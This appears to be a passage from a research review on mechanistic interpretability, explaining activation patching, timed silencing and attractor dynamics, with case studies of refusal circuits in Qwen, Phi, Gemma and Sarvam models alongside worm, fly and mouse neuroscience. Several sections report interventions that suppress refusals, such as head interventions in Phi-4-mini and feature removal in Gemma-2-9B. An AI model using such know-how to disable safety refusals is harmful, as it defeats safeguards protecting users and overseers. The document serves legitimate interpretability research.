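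In the maze agent, the strongest evidence came from an intervention that kept activity within its normal range. Clamping activity to zero, a value the units often take, in three arms of a cross-shaped maze sent the agent to the fourth arm every time, although all the paths were open. Moving the objects around made no difference, so the negative activity marks places to visit rather than particular keys. Clamping 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce the effect. Most of the successful attempts to redirect the agent by changing one channel at a single place, by contrast, needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity.

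## Swapping activity between matched runs

Silencing and steering can each put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. Interchange reduces this problem by taking the replacement activity from another run of the same network. The researcher needs a matched pair of prompts, one that evokes the mode and a control that is otherwise as similar as possible. Frank, for example, paired "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" with "What happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989?"

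Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves the activity of its parts, then runs it on the other prompt but overwrites one part's activity with the saved value. The output typically falls between the model's ordinary outputs for the two prompts. Repeating this for each part shows which ones account for the difference between those outputs.

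Swapping a part's activity between two prompts changes only what differs between them, while zeroing the part removes everything it carries. Heimersheim and Nanda use the sentence "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Swapping in activity from "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts that deal with the landmark, and swapping in activity from an Italian version of the sentence picks out the parts that store the language. A part that behaves identically on both prompts has no effect when swapped, even if the answer depends on it. Swapping can therefore screen out parts such as Mixtral's first-layer expert, which matters to almost everything the model does. However, it traces every difference between the prompts, including any the researcher failed to remove.

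### Necessity and sufficiency as shares of a gap

Let Y be some measure of the mode, such as the logit of a refusal, and let s be the prompt that evokes the mode and c the control. The gap between the two runs is

G = Y(s) − Y(c)

(this G has nothing to do with the toy network's relay unit). For a part h,

necessity = [Y(s) − Y(s; h ← c)] / G

sufficiency = [Y(c; h ← s) − Y(c)] / G

where "h ← c" means that h takes its activity from the control run. Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when the part receives its control activity. Sufficiency is the share that appears when the control run receives the part's activity from the mode. Researchers often call these two swaps "noising" and "denoising", and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likewise treats noising as the test of necessity and denoising as the test of sufficiency.

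In the toy network, we compare a run with food to one without, and measure the output at step 8, when the light is on. The output is +1 with food and −1 without, so G = 2. Swapping D's activity at step 6, or M's activity throughout the run, gives 100% for both necessity and sufficiency. Swapping A or W gives 50% for both, because the agent then stands still. Swapping C gives 0. Interchange therefore gives the full score to D, which direct attribution misses, but it doesn't distinguish D from M. If the network had only one executor, that executor would also score 100%, because the effects of everything earlier would pass through it.

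To find the order of the parts, a researcher can restrict the swap to the connection between two of them, so that only the receiving part gets the borrowed activity. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this method, called path patching, for distinguishing two arrangements that give the same result under ordinary interchange. An early head may affect the output only through a later head, or it may affect the output directly while the later head reads and boosts its signal. The later head is an amplifier only in the second arrangement.

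### Two heads that are both required

Suppose a refusal has a logit of 4 when heads A and B are both active and −4 otherwise. Both are active on the evoking prompt and neither is active on the control, so the gap G is 8. Replacing A's activity in the evoking run with its control activity lowers the logit from 4 to −4, so A's necessity is 100%. Inserting A's evoking activity into the control run leaves the logit at −4, because B is still inactive, so A's sufficiency is 0%. B has the same scores. In the control run, the gap closes only when the activity of both heads is inserted.

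| How A and B combine | Necessity of A | Sufficiency of A |
|---|---|---|
| Both are required | 100% | 0% |
| Either is enough | 0% | 100% |
| Their effects add equally | 50% | 50% |

When both heads are required, each has a necessity of 100%, so the total is 200%. Necessity therefore doesn't measure a head's share of the effect, and summing it across heads can mislead.

The difference between the two measures is the interaction I from the discussion of gates, divided by G. Necessity times G is the effect of the head's activity when the rest of the network is processing the evoking prompt, and sufficiency times G is the effect of the same activity when the rest is processing the control. So

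necessity − sufficiency = I / G

which is 100% when both heads are required, −100% when either is enough, and 0 when their effects add.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify the connections into a component as AND, OR or ADDER, which correspond to the three rows of the table. They prove that noising finds all the AND and ADDER connections but can miss some of the OR ones, while denoising finds all the OR and ADDER connections but can miss some of the AND ones. Most automated search methods use only noising. Chen and colleagues run both, and label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. The two searches must be equally strict, or some ADDER connections will be mislabelled. In the language models they tested, AND connections often joined routes with different functions that were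 all necessary, while OR connections typically joined backup routes for the same function.

Low sufficiency is therefore ambiguous. Frank treats a head with both necessity and sufficiency as a candidate trigger, and one with necessity but little sufficiency as a candidate amplifier. But two triggers that the network needs at the same time would both count as amplifiers under this rule.

### Four tests of how a refusal starts

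Detecting a sensitive topic does not determine how a model responds, so in *How Alignment Routes* Frank looked for the components that turn detection into refusal in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. His main prompt sets were 120 pairs on Chinese politics and 120 pairs that each match a harmful request with a harmless one of similar structure.

He began with direct attribution, scoring how much each head pushes the output towards refusal words and away from the first word of the answer to the control prompt. In Qwen, the layer 17 head that he later called the gate ranked 292nd of 1,152 on the 120 political pairs, and 149th on an earlier set of 24. The highest-ranked heads were near the output.

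The next test, directional intervention, changes the part of a head's output that lies along a direction for sensitive content. The change is large enough to reverse the signal rather than remove it. To measure the effect, Frank had the model write a short answer to each control prompt and calculated how improbable the same answer was after the sensitive prompt. In Qwen, a head in layer 22 had the largest effect, reducing the gap in improbability between the two prompts by 8.8%. The layer-17 head came sixth on the 24 pairs, with a reduction of 1.8%.

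Frank then applied interchange to the top ten heads from this ranking, using the same measure. For each pair, he swapped one head's activity at all the prompt tokens that the two prompts shared by position. Of the ten, the layer-17 head had the strongest combination of the two effects, necessity (1.13%) and sufficiency (0.34%). To check this against chance, he randomly reversed the signs of the two effects, pair by pair, 10,000 times. The product of the two average effects never reached the observed value in these draws, either for this head or for the best of the ten.

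In the last test, knockout, he set the layer-17 head's output to zero and recalculated the direct attribution of six later heads. Five of them pushed less towards refusal. In a small control on 20 pairs, removing the layer-17 head reduced the later heads' contributions by 10.5% on average. Removing each of ten random heads at similar depths reduced them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most.

In Phi and Gemma, the best interchange candidate was a head in layer 13, which also had the largest directional effect. The table gives the results for the early head in each model.

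| | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 1.13% | 3.37% | 8.45% |
| Sufficiency | 0.34% | 3.31% | 1.34% |
| Interaction (necessity − sufficiency) | 0.79% | 0.06% | 7.11% |
| Later heads weaker after knockout | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Later heads stronger after knockout | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These results support treating the head that Frank calls a gate as a trigger. It comes early, its activity moves a control run some way towards the mode, and several later heads depend on it. The swaps changed its activity only while the model was reading the prompt, so the measured effects come from what it did before the answer began. The timed test that a trigger must also pass is still missing. It is less clear that the head is a gate, meaning that its effect interacts with the rest of the network. In Gemma most of its effect depends on the rest of the network, but in Phi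 the interaction is close to zero, so on this measure the head's effect is simply added to that of the other components.

In each model, one of the later heads tested contributed more towards refusal after the knockout, by more than chance would explain, which complicates the idea that a trigger activates amplifiers. In Phi, this was the head that Frank identifies as the top amplifier. It may have been compensating for the knocked-out head, or it may get its signal from elsewhere.

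### How much the single head explains

A necessity of 1.13% is tiny, although dividing the gap equally among Qwen's 1,152 heads would give each only 0.09%. The figure may be low partly because other heads compensate, which Heimersheim and Nanda note can make up about 70% of a lost contribution. Much of the rest probably comes from other components. Frank reports that ten heads spread over five layers had 3.31 times the necessity of the early head alone. Even for Gemma's head, which has the highest necessity, that ratio would give only 28% of the gap.

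The gap may reflect more than refusal. Frank scores the answer to the control prompt, which for the pair above may well mention the Berlin Wall. That answer is less probable after a question about Tiananmen Square simply because the topic has changed, so a head that carried only the name of the place could show some necessity and sufficiency. The layer-17 head concentrates its attention on the politically sensitive word, which is consistent with either triggering refusal or carrying the topic. The test against chance can't separate these explanations. Swapping the head's activity between two harmless topics that differ as much as the original pair could, because a refusal trigger should then have almost no effect.

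Qwen also refuses few of the political prompts. An automated count found refusals on 9 of the 120, including all eight about Tiananmen Square. In a separate run of 120 prompts, the automated count was again 9, but two human raters counted 22 and 44. Most of the pairs therefore compare an ordinary answer with an evasive, slanted or accurate one, not with a refusal. So the layer-17 head may help start a more general change in how the model answers than a switch to refusing.

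The search was also narrow. Frank ran interchange on fewer than 1% of Qwen's heads, which he chose with the directional test, so he could have missed a trigger that does not write along the detection direction. About half of the heads ranked 7th to 20th in that test changed when he used a different set of prompts. He also screened nine more models and found candidates with necessities of 1.0 to 4.7%, but he did not run knockouts in those models. The work is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, though its code and data are public.

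For Phi, Frank also tested whether the model still refused. He generated answers to harmful requests under six conditions. Human raters labelled 33 answers per condition without knowing which condition each answer came from.

| Intervention in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The early head alone | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads across layers | 8 |
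| Mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

Intervening on the single head made no detectable difference to refusals. With only 33 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 15-point fall in refusals to an 8-point rise, so a modest effect is possible. Refusal was also at its ceiling, which can hide a small effect. Intervening on the ten heads had a large effect, so control of refusal in Phi is spread over several layers. But the comparison lacks a control with random groups of ten heads. In Gemma, intervening on all the selected groups of heads together changed refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30. Gemma's early head had the largest necessity of the three models, so an effect on the internal measure is a poor guide to the effect on behaviour.

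### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Frank's account assumes that detecting the content and refusing are different computations. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this from three chat models, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2. In these models, a few fixed tokens follow the user's request to mark its end. Zhao and colleagues compared activity at the last token of the request and at the last of the fixed tokens.

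Models usually refuse harmful requests, so the signals for harmfulness and refusal are hard to separate on ordinary prompts. Zhao and colleagues therefore used cases where the models answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. At the last token of the request, activity in these cases mostly resembled activity on other requests of the same kind (harmful or harmless), and at the last fixed token it resembled activity on other requests with the same outcome (answered or refused).

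They computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one. The cosine similarity between the two averaged about 0.1 in Llama-2, but adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of these requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%, so the refusal rate alone would not have distinguished the two directions.

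Zhao and colleagues then changed the task so that the two directions should push the model toward opposite answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction shifted answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For a harmful request, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

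This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, because it moved the answer away from a refusal. The evidence that the refusal direction does not affect the judgement is weaker. "No" is itself a typical refusal word, so the refusal direction may promote it regardless of the model's judgement, which could hide a change in that judgement. Zhao and colleagues report similar results with other wordings of the question.

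The harmfulness direction thus behaves like an early signal that can lead to refusal, and the refusal direction is closer to the executors. If both directions belong to one pathway, the trigger that Frank was looking for should lie between them. Neither study tested this directly, but a researcher could swap only the activity along the harmfulness direction between matched prompts, then measure activity along the refusal direction at the later token with and without a candidate head.

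### Separating a condition from the response to it

An ordinary matched pair changes both the condition and the response, so a successful swap may transfer either. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, designed prompts that separate the two. Each prompt contains a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. The rule puts the network in a mode in the sense used here, because the same number gets the other answer under the swapped rule.

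If the number in the base prompt is 7, for example, the condition is true and the answer is "dog". Thavarasa and Sukumar replaced the whole residual stream at the prompt's last token, one layer at a time, with activity from three other prompts, called donors.

| Donor prompt | Condition | Donor's answer | Output if the layer carries the condition | Output if the layer carries the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
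| Same rule, number 3 | False | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 7 | True | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 3 | False | dog | cat | dog |

Donors with a swapped rule can distinguish the two possibilities, but the usual donor, which changes only the number, can't. With English prompts in the language model Gemma-3-4B, the effect of swaps at layers 20 to 22 followed the condition. The swapped-rule donor with the number 7 never changed the answer, while the one with the number 3 changed it in 97 to 100% of cases. At layer 23 the pattern reversed, and the donor with 7 changed the answer in 99% of cases and the donor with 3 in 0%. Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the test in three models and six languages. In 17 of the 18 combinations, a layer that carried the condition met their strict criterion, and the remaining combination narrowly missed it.

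These results also suggest that the rule affects the last token after layer 22, presumably when attention heads in layer 23 bring in information from the rule or the examples. A swap at layer 22 replaces the last token's entire residual stream with the donor's, including any information about the donor's rule, yet the model still applies the rule from its own prompt.

It is unclear whether these layers carry the truth of the condition or just the number, because every donor with a false condition also has a different number. Thavarasa and Sukumar found that swapping activity at the number's own token had no effect by layer 20, which suggests that the model had already used the number. They did not run the more direct test of using a donor with the same number but a different threshold.

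They also looked for a part that selects the answer once the condition is known. They trained between one and eight directions so that swapping activity along only those directions would reverse "dog" and "cat". This worked on every held-out prompt in all three models, which could have been mistaken for proof of a general switch if they had not also tested a second pair of words. On prompts that used "fox" and "owl", swapping along the same directions changed the answer in at most 1.3% of cases. The directions found in Gemma-3-4B did work on Tamil and Chinese prompts that kept "dog" and "cat" in English. The directions therefore seem to control a particular pair of words, and so to act near the executors, rather than as a general switch.

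Directions trained on two pairs of words at once also failed on "fox" and "owl". The model could still have a general selector that a few directions at one layer can't capture. These near-perfect rates are not directly comparable with Frank's 1%, because Thavarasa and Sukumar swapped everything at one token, whereas Frank swapped the output of one head. A whole residual stream can carry the combined effect of many weak components, so the high rates identify a stage of the computation but not the heads responsible.

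### Two styles of refusal

The same question about detectors and executors applies to different kinds of refusal. Google's Gemma-2-9B refuses harmful requests with warnings about danger, but tends to respond to questions about its hidden instructions with phrases such as "as a large language model". In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) ask whether these responses come from two separate circuits or from two detectors that feed one shared executor.

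They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were more active for harmful requests or for questions about the model than for ordinary questions, then removed each set at layer 20. Removing the harm features reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% but left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Removing the self-reference features reduced refusals of questions about the model from 100% to 35%, and refusals of harmful requests only from 100% to 95%. However, the 35% comes from a classifier that looks for typical refusal phrases. When a language model judged the answers, it classified most of the lost refusals as evasions, and disclosures hardly increased.

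To tell the two arrangements apart, Khindkar and Povarova repeated the removal at layers 9, 20 and 31 and scored how fully the model complied, from 0 to 5.

| Features removed | Prompts tested | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Harmful requests | +0.05 | +0.85 | +0.75 |
| Self-reference | Questions about the model | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

Khindkar and Povarova favour separate circuits because the two profiles differ, but the profiles could differ just as much if separate detectors developed at different depths and then fed a shared executor. One result points towards sharing. Removing the harm features at layer 31 also raised compliance on questions about the model by 0.65 points, compared with 0.05 at layer 20. They suggest that layer 31 encodes the language of refusal more than its subject, which is roughly what a shared executor would do.

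Their steering experiment also suggests some overlap. They added a direction for harmful content at layer 20 while the model answered questions about itself. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions of the same size. The components that word these refusals therefore respond to a harm signal that the question would not normally produce. Adding a self-reference direction to harmful requests had a much smaller effect.

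This evidence is inconclusive because the removal tests used only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind and three of the model's 42 layers, and the confidence interval for the 0.65-point effect runs from 0.05 to 1.35. Interchange would give a more direct answer if a researcher paired each kind of refused prompt with ordinary questions and measured the sufficiency of the same late heads in both sets of pairs. Heads that carried the refusal in both sets would be a shared executor, while the circuits would be separate if each kind of refusal depended on its own late heads.

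## Finding what keeps a mode going

To separate the part that starts a mode from the part that maintains it, a researcher has to vary when they intervene. Interchange doesn't distinguish the toy network's trigger, D, from its maintainer, M. The early attention head that Frank found still needs a timed test.

### Silencing, cues and pulses

A researcher can silence a component briefly before the mode starts, as it starts, or after it has started. In the toy network, silencing after the start separated M from D. Silencing that ends before the mode starts is mainly a control. If it still prevents the mode, the component may prepare the network for the switch, or the silencing may have left a disturbance that would distort the other results too.

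The experimenter has to remove the original cue before the late test. Suppose food stayed in front of the toy agent from step 6 to step 15, and D fired at each step. Silencing M at step 10 would make the agent withdraw once, but D would turn M back on at step 11, and the agent would approach again at step 12. M would then look like a gate. If the experimenter removes the food after step 6, the agent keeps withdrawing after the same lesion, as it should when a maintainer fails. Removing the cue also reveals networks that have no maintainer and stay in a mode only because the cue is still present.

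Another test is to activate a component briefly and compare how long the effect lasts with how quickly the component's own activity decays. A unit that keeps half its activity at each step has less than 0.1% left after ten steps, so if the effect is still there after a hundred, something else must be holding the state. The cause may be outside the network. For example, if a pulse sends an agent into a food patch, the agent may keep grazing only because food now surrounds it. The experimenter should therefore prevent or undo the behaviour before checking whether the mode remains.

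### Fixed points

A recurrent network can hold a mode if its activity has more than one stable fixed point. A fixed point is a pattern of activity that the network's own updates leave unchanged, and it is stable if activity returns to it after a small disturbance. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fixed Point Attractor Theory Bridges Structure and Function in C. elegans*, use this idea to explain how a worm's neurons switch between forward and backward movement.

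Their simplest case is a single neuron that excites itself. With numbers chosen for illustration, its activity x settles where

x = w / (1 + e^(−4(x − 1)))

and w is the strength of the connection to itself. If w = 1, the only solution is about 0.02, so any pulse fades away. If w = 2, there are three solutions, at about 0.04, 1 and 1.96. The middle one is unstable. From anywhere below 1 the activity falls to 0.04, and from anywhere above 1 it climbs to 1.96. A pulse that pushes the activity past 1 therefore leaves the neuron on, and a weaker one has no lasting effect. The foragers' command neuron holds itself on in the same way.

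A wiring diagram can suggest where to look for a maintainer but can't identify one. Among 279 of the worm's neurons, Liu and colleagues counted 34 that connect to themselves, 252 pairs linked in both directions by chemical synapses alone, and 93 pairs linked by both chemical and electrical synapses. Any of these loops could hold a state if its connections were strong enough. But the neuron with w = 1 doesn't hold a state, even though it has the same wiring as the neuron with w = 2, which does.

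### Two units that inhibit each other

Two units can also hold a mode without exciting themselves, if each suppresses the other. Call them U and V, with activities u and v between 0 and 1. Each receives a constant input of 1, minus twice the other's activity, and moves halfway to its new target at every step:

u → ½u + ½c(1 − 2v)

v → ½v + ½c(1 − 2u + p)

Here c replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1, and p is a pulse that the experimenter can give to V.

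Without a pulse, the network has three fixed points. At (1, 0), U is fully on and keeps V off, and at (0, 1), V is fully on and keeps U off. Both are stable. For example, if v rises from 0 to 0.1 while U is on, v halves at every later step and u returns to 1 after a small dip. The third, (⅓, ⅓), is unstable because any small difference between the units grows by half at each step.

The size of pulse needed to switch from U to V depends on how long it lasts. Because the two units follow the same rule once the pulse is over, whichever is more active at that moment wins. A pulse of 1 or less does nothing, because U's inhibition cancels it. A single step is never enough, since v can reach only 0.5 while u is still 1. After two steps of a pulse between 1 and 2,

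u = (3 − p)/2 and v = ¾(p − 1)

so V is ahead if p is greater than 1.8. Three steps need a pulse above about 1.42 and four need one above about 1.25. If the pulse continues for long enough, anything above 1 will do.

The table follows u and v after two-step pulses just below and just above the threshold.

| Step | u, v with a pulse of 1.7 | u, v with a pulse of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00 |
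| 1 | 1.00, 0.35 | 1.00, 0.45 |
| 2 (pulse ends) | 0.65, 0.53 | 0.55, 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.40, 0.31 | 0.30, 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.44, 0.23 | 0.23, 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.57, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.57 |
| 12 | 0.92, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.92 |

At step 4 the two runs still look similar, because both have drifted close to the unstable point. An experimenter who measured the behaviour then could easily misjudge whether the pulse had switched the mode.

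When U is on in this circuit, silencing it for one step lets v rise to 0.5, and the network switches permanently to V. Silencing V instead changes nothing, because V is already off, so V seems to play no part. Its role shows only when we try to cause a switch while V is silenced, because no pulse to V can then end U's mode.

Silencing U and V and then releasing them together helps distinguish this circuit from a self-exciting unit. A self-exciting unit stays off after release, so the network returns to its default mode every time. U and V instead approach the balance point, and noise determines which of them ends up active.

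### Steering and turning in a worm

The worm *C. elegans* switches modes as it searches for the source of a smell or taste. In *State-switching navigation strategies in C. elegans are beneficial for chemotaxis*, Chen, Pillow and Leifer (2025) tracked worms in gradients of salt or the odour butanone. They fitted a statistical model that inferred hidden states from the worms' movements. Two states fitted the data much better than one, and a third or fourth brought no significant improvement.

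In the steering state, which lasted 8.1 seconds on average, a worm adjusted its course gradually and seldom turned sharply, regardless of how the concentration of the smell was changing. In the turning state, which lasted 4.6 seconds on average, it turned sharply much more often, at a rate that depended closely on how the concentration was changing. These states count as modes here because the same change in smell leads to different behaviour in each.

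A worm is more likely to enter the turning state when it senses a falling concentration, and more likely to leave it when it senses a rising one. This helps to explain how worms leave a bout of turns heading the right way without tracking their own direction. They headed up the gradient after 62% of bouts, compared with 53% of single turns. A version of the model in which the states changed independently of the senses did no better than one with no states.

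Chen and colleagues also used light to activate a sensory neuron that normally responds when an odour disappears. This made worms more likely to enter the turning state, so the neuron can help trigger it. Disrupting any one of three types of neuron that receive signals from the worm's smell and taste neurons changed the worms' movement but largely preserved how their senses controlled the switching, so none of the three alone seems to be the switch.

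To show how a small circuit could produce these states, they simulated two units that inhibit each other, one for steering and one for turning. Both receive a signal that reflects recent changes in concentration, and the more active unit sets the worm's behaviour. Unlike U and V above, they also receive random noise, which can help end a state. Simulated worms with this circuit reached the source more often than those without it. The circuit is only a candidate explanation, because nobody has found it in the worm, and a self-exciting unit might produce the same states. If the worm does have such a pair, silencing one unit should leave the worm stuck in the other unit's state.

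### Silencing a memory while it is in use

In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) silenced groups of units at different moments in a memory task. They trained mice to compare two tones, each high or low, with a one-second delay after each tone. After the second delay, a mouse had to lick a spout if the tones matched and hold still if they didn't. The first tone sets a brief mode, because it determines how the mouse should respond to the second.

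The researchers recorded 515 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, and sorted them into clusters by when they were active. One cluster distinguished the tones while they were playing. Another carried information about the first tone during the first delay and about the coming choice during the second.

When Osako and colleagues inhibited the whole region with light, the mice became less accurate in every period tested, so the result does not separate starting a memory from keeping it. Silencing one cluster in an animal is also hard because neurons from different clusters are intermingled. The researchers therefore trained recurrent networks of 450 units to perform the task and fitted 389 of the units to the recorded activity of these two clusters.

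Silencing the stimulus cluster impaired performance only if it happened while the network was processing a tone, and silencing the memory cluster did so only in the last half-second of a delay. This is partly expected, because the clusters were defined by when they were active, and silencing nearly inactive units should do little. The memory cluster result is more informative because the silencing ended just as the second tone began or the response was due, so the cluster could work again when the network needed the memory. Performance still suffered, which suggests that the cluster was holding the information and that the rest of the network could not restore it in time.

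Cutting the connections from the stimulus cluster to the memory cluster during the tones also impaired performance, as one would expect if the stimulus cluster passes on information about the tones. Surprisingly, silencing the whole memory cluster during the tones did not. The experiments don't establish why. A silenced cluster may still be able to pick up the tone from lingering activity once the silencing ends, while an active cluster that doesn't receive the tone may settle into the wrong state and then be hard to correct.

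### Starting and sustaining courtship in flies

In male fruit flies, some neurons start a social state and others sustain it. A group called P1 makes a male sing to a female by vibrating his wing, and he can keep singing after a short burst of P1 activity ends. That doesn't prove that he is in a lasting internal state, because singing might itself stimulate more singing.

*P1 interneurons promote a persistent internal state that enhances inter-male aggression* describes an experiment that removed this loop. The experimenters activated P1 in males kept apart from each other, then waited ten minutes before letting them meet. The extra singing had stopped by then, but the males were still more aggressive than usual, so something inside each fly had kept the state going without the behaviour.

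P1 neurons don't stay active, so their own firing can't maintain this state. *Neurons that Function within an Integrator to Promote a Persistent Behavioral State* (Jung, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019) identifies a second group, pCd, that P1 activates indirectly and that does stay active. The lasting courtship and aggression that follow P1 activation require pCd. Meeting a female briefly also makes a male more aggressive for some time, and interrupting pCd activity eliminates this effect.

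P1 is therefore a trigger for the lasting state, and pCd helps to maintain it. Activating pCd alone does little, whereas a pulse in the toy network's M starts approach mode. When a female's cues are present, activating pCd strengthens and prolongs courtship or aggression, so it also acts as an amplifier. Jung and colleagues conclude that pCd is necessary but not sufficient for the persistent activity, which suggests that it belongs to a larger group that maintains the state. An experimenter who expected stimulating any maintainer to start its mode would have wrongly ruled out pCd.

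A plausible circuit for persistence failed a similar test in female flies. In *Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila*, Chiu, Robie and colleagues (2025) stimulated a group of neurons called aIPg for about 30 seconds while a sliding door separated the females. When the researchers removed the door ten minutes later, the flies were still unusually aggressive. Stimulating another group, pC1d, made flies aggressive only during the stimulation.

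The two groups excite each other, which could have sustained the aggression, but activity in aIPg faded with a time constant of about five seconds after stimulation, far too fast to last ten minutes. Suppressing pC1d did not end the lasting aggression either. The flies in that test could interact throughout, so their fights may have helped to keep them aggressive, but this does not weaken the evidence from the recordings. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the state depends on neurons further downstream, or on slow chemical signals. An ordinary artificial recurrent network has no such signals and its weights stay fixed after training, so the state must be in the activity that passes from one step to the next.

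Several components may also keep a lasting mode going. In *Deconstructing a behavioral state*, Baskoylu, Kundra and colleagues (2026) studied the state that worms enter after repeated unpleasant stimuli. They identified neurons that sustain different features of this state, such as a change in speed or a stronger reaction to the next unpleasant stimulus. These neurons work in parallel and keep their activity going by different mechanisms. Silencing one component might therefore remove only part of a mode.

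### What persists in a transformer

A transformer passes information from one token to the next only through the text itself and the keys and values computed by its attention heads. It has no unit that carries its activity forward as M does. Each head computes a key and a value for every token. At a later token, the head compares that token's query with the earlier keys, which determines how much of each value it takes in. The model usually stores the keys and values so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

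In an undisturbed run, the text determines the keys and values, so they are not an independent memory, but they still allow a mode to persist in different ways. Suppose an instruction early in the prompt puts a model into refusal mode. At each new token, the model may attend to the instruction again, or it may read an earlier decision to refuse from activity stored at later tokens, such as those at the end of the prompt. Or it may keep refusing because the reply already contains an apology.

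A researcher can separate these routes by changing one source of information after the reply has begun and leaving the others intact. The table shows what should happen if only one route keeps the mode going and the stored activity lies at the end of the prompt.

| Change after the reply has begun | Mode held by rereading the cue | Mode held by stored activity | Mode held by the reply's words |
|---|---|---|---|
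| Block attention to the cue | Ends | Continues | Continues |
| Replace the keys and values after the cue with those from a control run that has the same reply | Continues | Ends | Continues |
| Replace the reply with words from a control run | Continues | Continues | Ends |

In the control run for the keys and values, the researcher replaces the cue with a neutral instruction but forces the run to contain the same reply. Otherwise, swapping the keys and values would also bring in different words. Blocking attention to the cue shifts that attention to other tokens, so the researcher should compare the result with that of blocking attention to the same number of unrelated tokens.

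If each route can sustain the mode on its own, none of these changes will end it alone, and the researcher has to combine them. For example, deleting the cue and rerunning the model on the remaining text removes both the cue and any activity derived from it, leaving only the reply's words. If the model still refuses, those words are enough to sustain the refusal. If it stops refusing, blocking attention to the cue in the original run will show whether the model was still attending to the cue or using stored activity derived from it.

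### One push, or a push at every token

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model often refuses a harmful request in English but complies with the same request in another language. They took the difference between the model's average activity on harmful and on harmless prompts as a harm direction, and compared adding it once with adding it at every generated token.

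They first added the direction at layer 10 in a single pass through the network, then used the logit lens to read the log probability of a refusal word at later layers.

| Layer | Without the direction | With the direction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.05 | −4.35 | +1.70 |
| 12 | −10.60 | −8.98 | +1.62 |
| 14 | −17.51 | −16.89 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −38.39 | −39.70 | −1.31 |

A rise of 1.70 nats (natural-log units) multiplies the probability by about 5.5. Kompella and Mahajan say this effect decays within about two layers, but their figures show it almost intact at layer 12 and clearly weaker at layer 14. It had disappeared by the output, where the probability was tiny with or without the push, perhaps because this model would not normally start a refusal at that point in the text.

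When Kompella and Mahajan instead added the direction at layer 10 for every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (95% interval 50 to 78%). It refused only 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same size produced refusals for about 13% of the harmful requests. They conclude that refusal develops over the course of generation and that no single pass produces it.

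The two experiments measure different things, so they don't isolate the effect of repetition. One measures the score of a refusal word at a single position, and the other counts refusals in finished replies. The missing condition would add the direction at one token, let the model write its whole reply and count the refusals.

Repeatedly adding the direction might also work if the harm signal is only a weak trigger and doesn't maintain the refusal. Suppose that each addition has an independent 0.5% chance of starting a refusal, which then continues unaided. Over 200 tokens, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. To test whether the signal is a trigger or a maintainer, a researcher could stop adding the direction as soon as the model begins to refuse and see whether the refusal continues. Stopping after different numbers of tokens would show how much exposure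 the switch needs.

The harm direction is also nearly at right angles to the change in activity that accompanies refusal, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. This is consistent with the harm direction acting as a trigger whose signal other components turn into a refusal. However, the evidence about generation comes from one model. The second model studied doesn't write out its reasoning, and this test was not repeated on it.

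### Commitment to a way of reasoning

A model's own first word can set a mode that lasts for pages. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* reports that, on mathematics questions, opening the reasoning with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently led two distilled models to backtrack. Their answers also included more checking and were more often right. The questions were the same each time, so this is a clean case of different histories producing different modes.

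The models do not reliably choose the more suitable mode. On arithmetic in an unfamiliar base, such as 6 + 3 in base 7, they mostly reasoned linearly, although forcing them to backtrack improved performance by up to 60%. On questions about capital cities, they tended to reason at length but did better after an opening such as "To", which led to shorter, more linear reasoning. The paper attributes this to the training data, which mixed both styles of reasoning without showing when to use each. The models may therefore have learned to choose a style based on irrelevant features of the wording.

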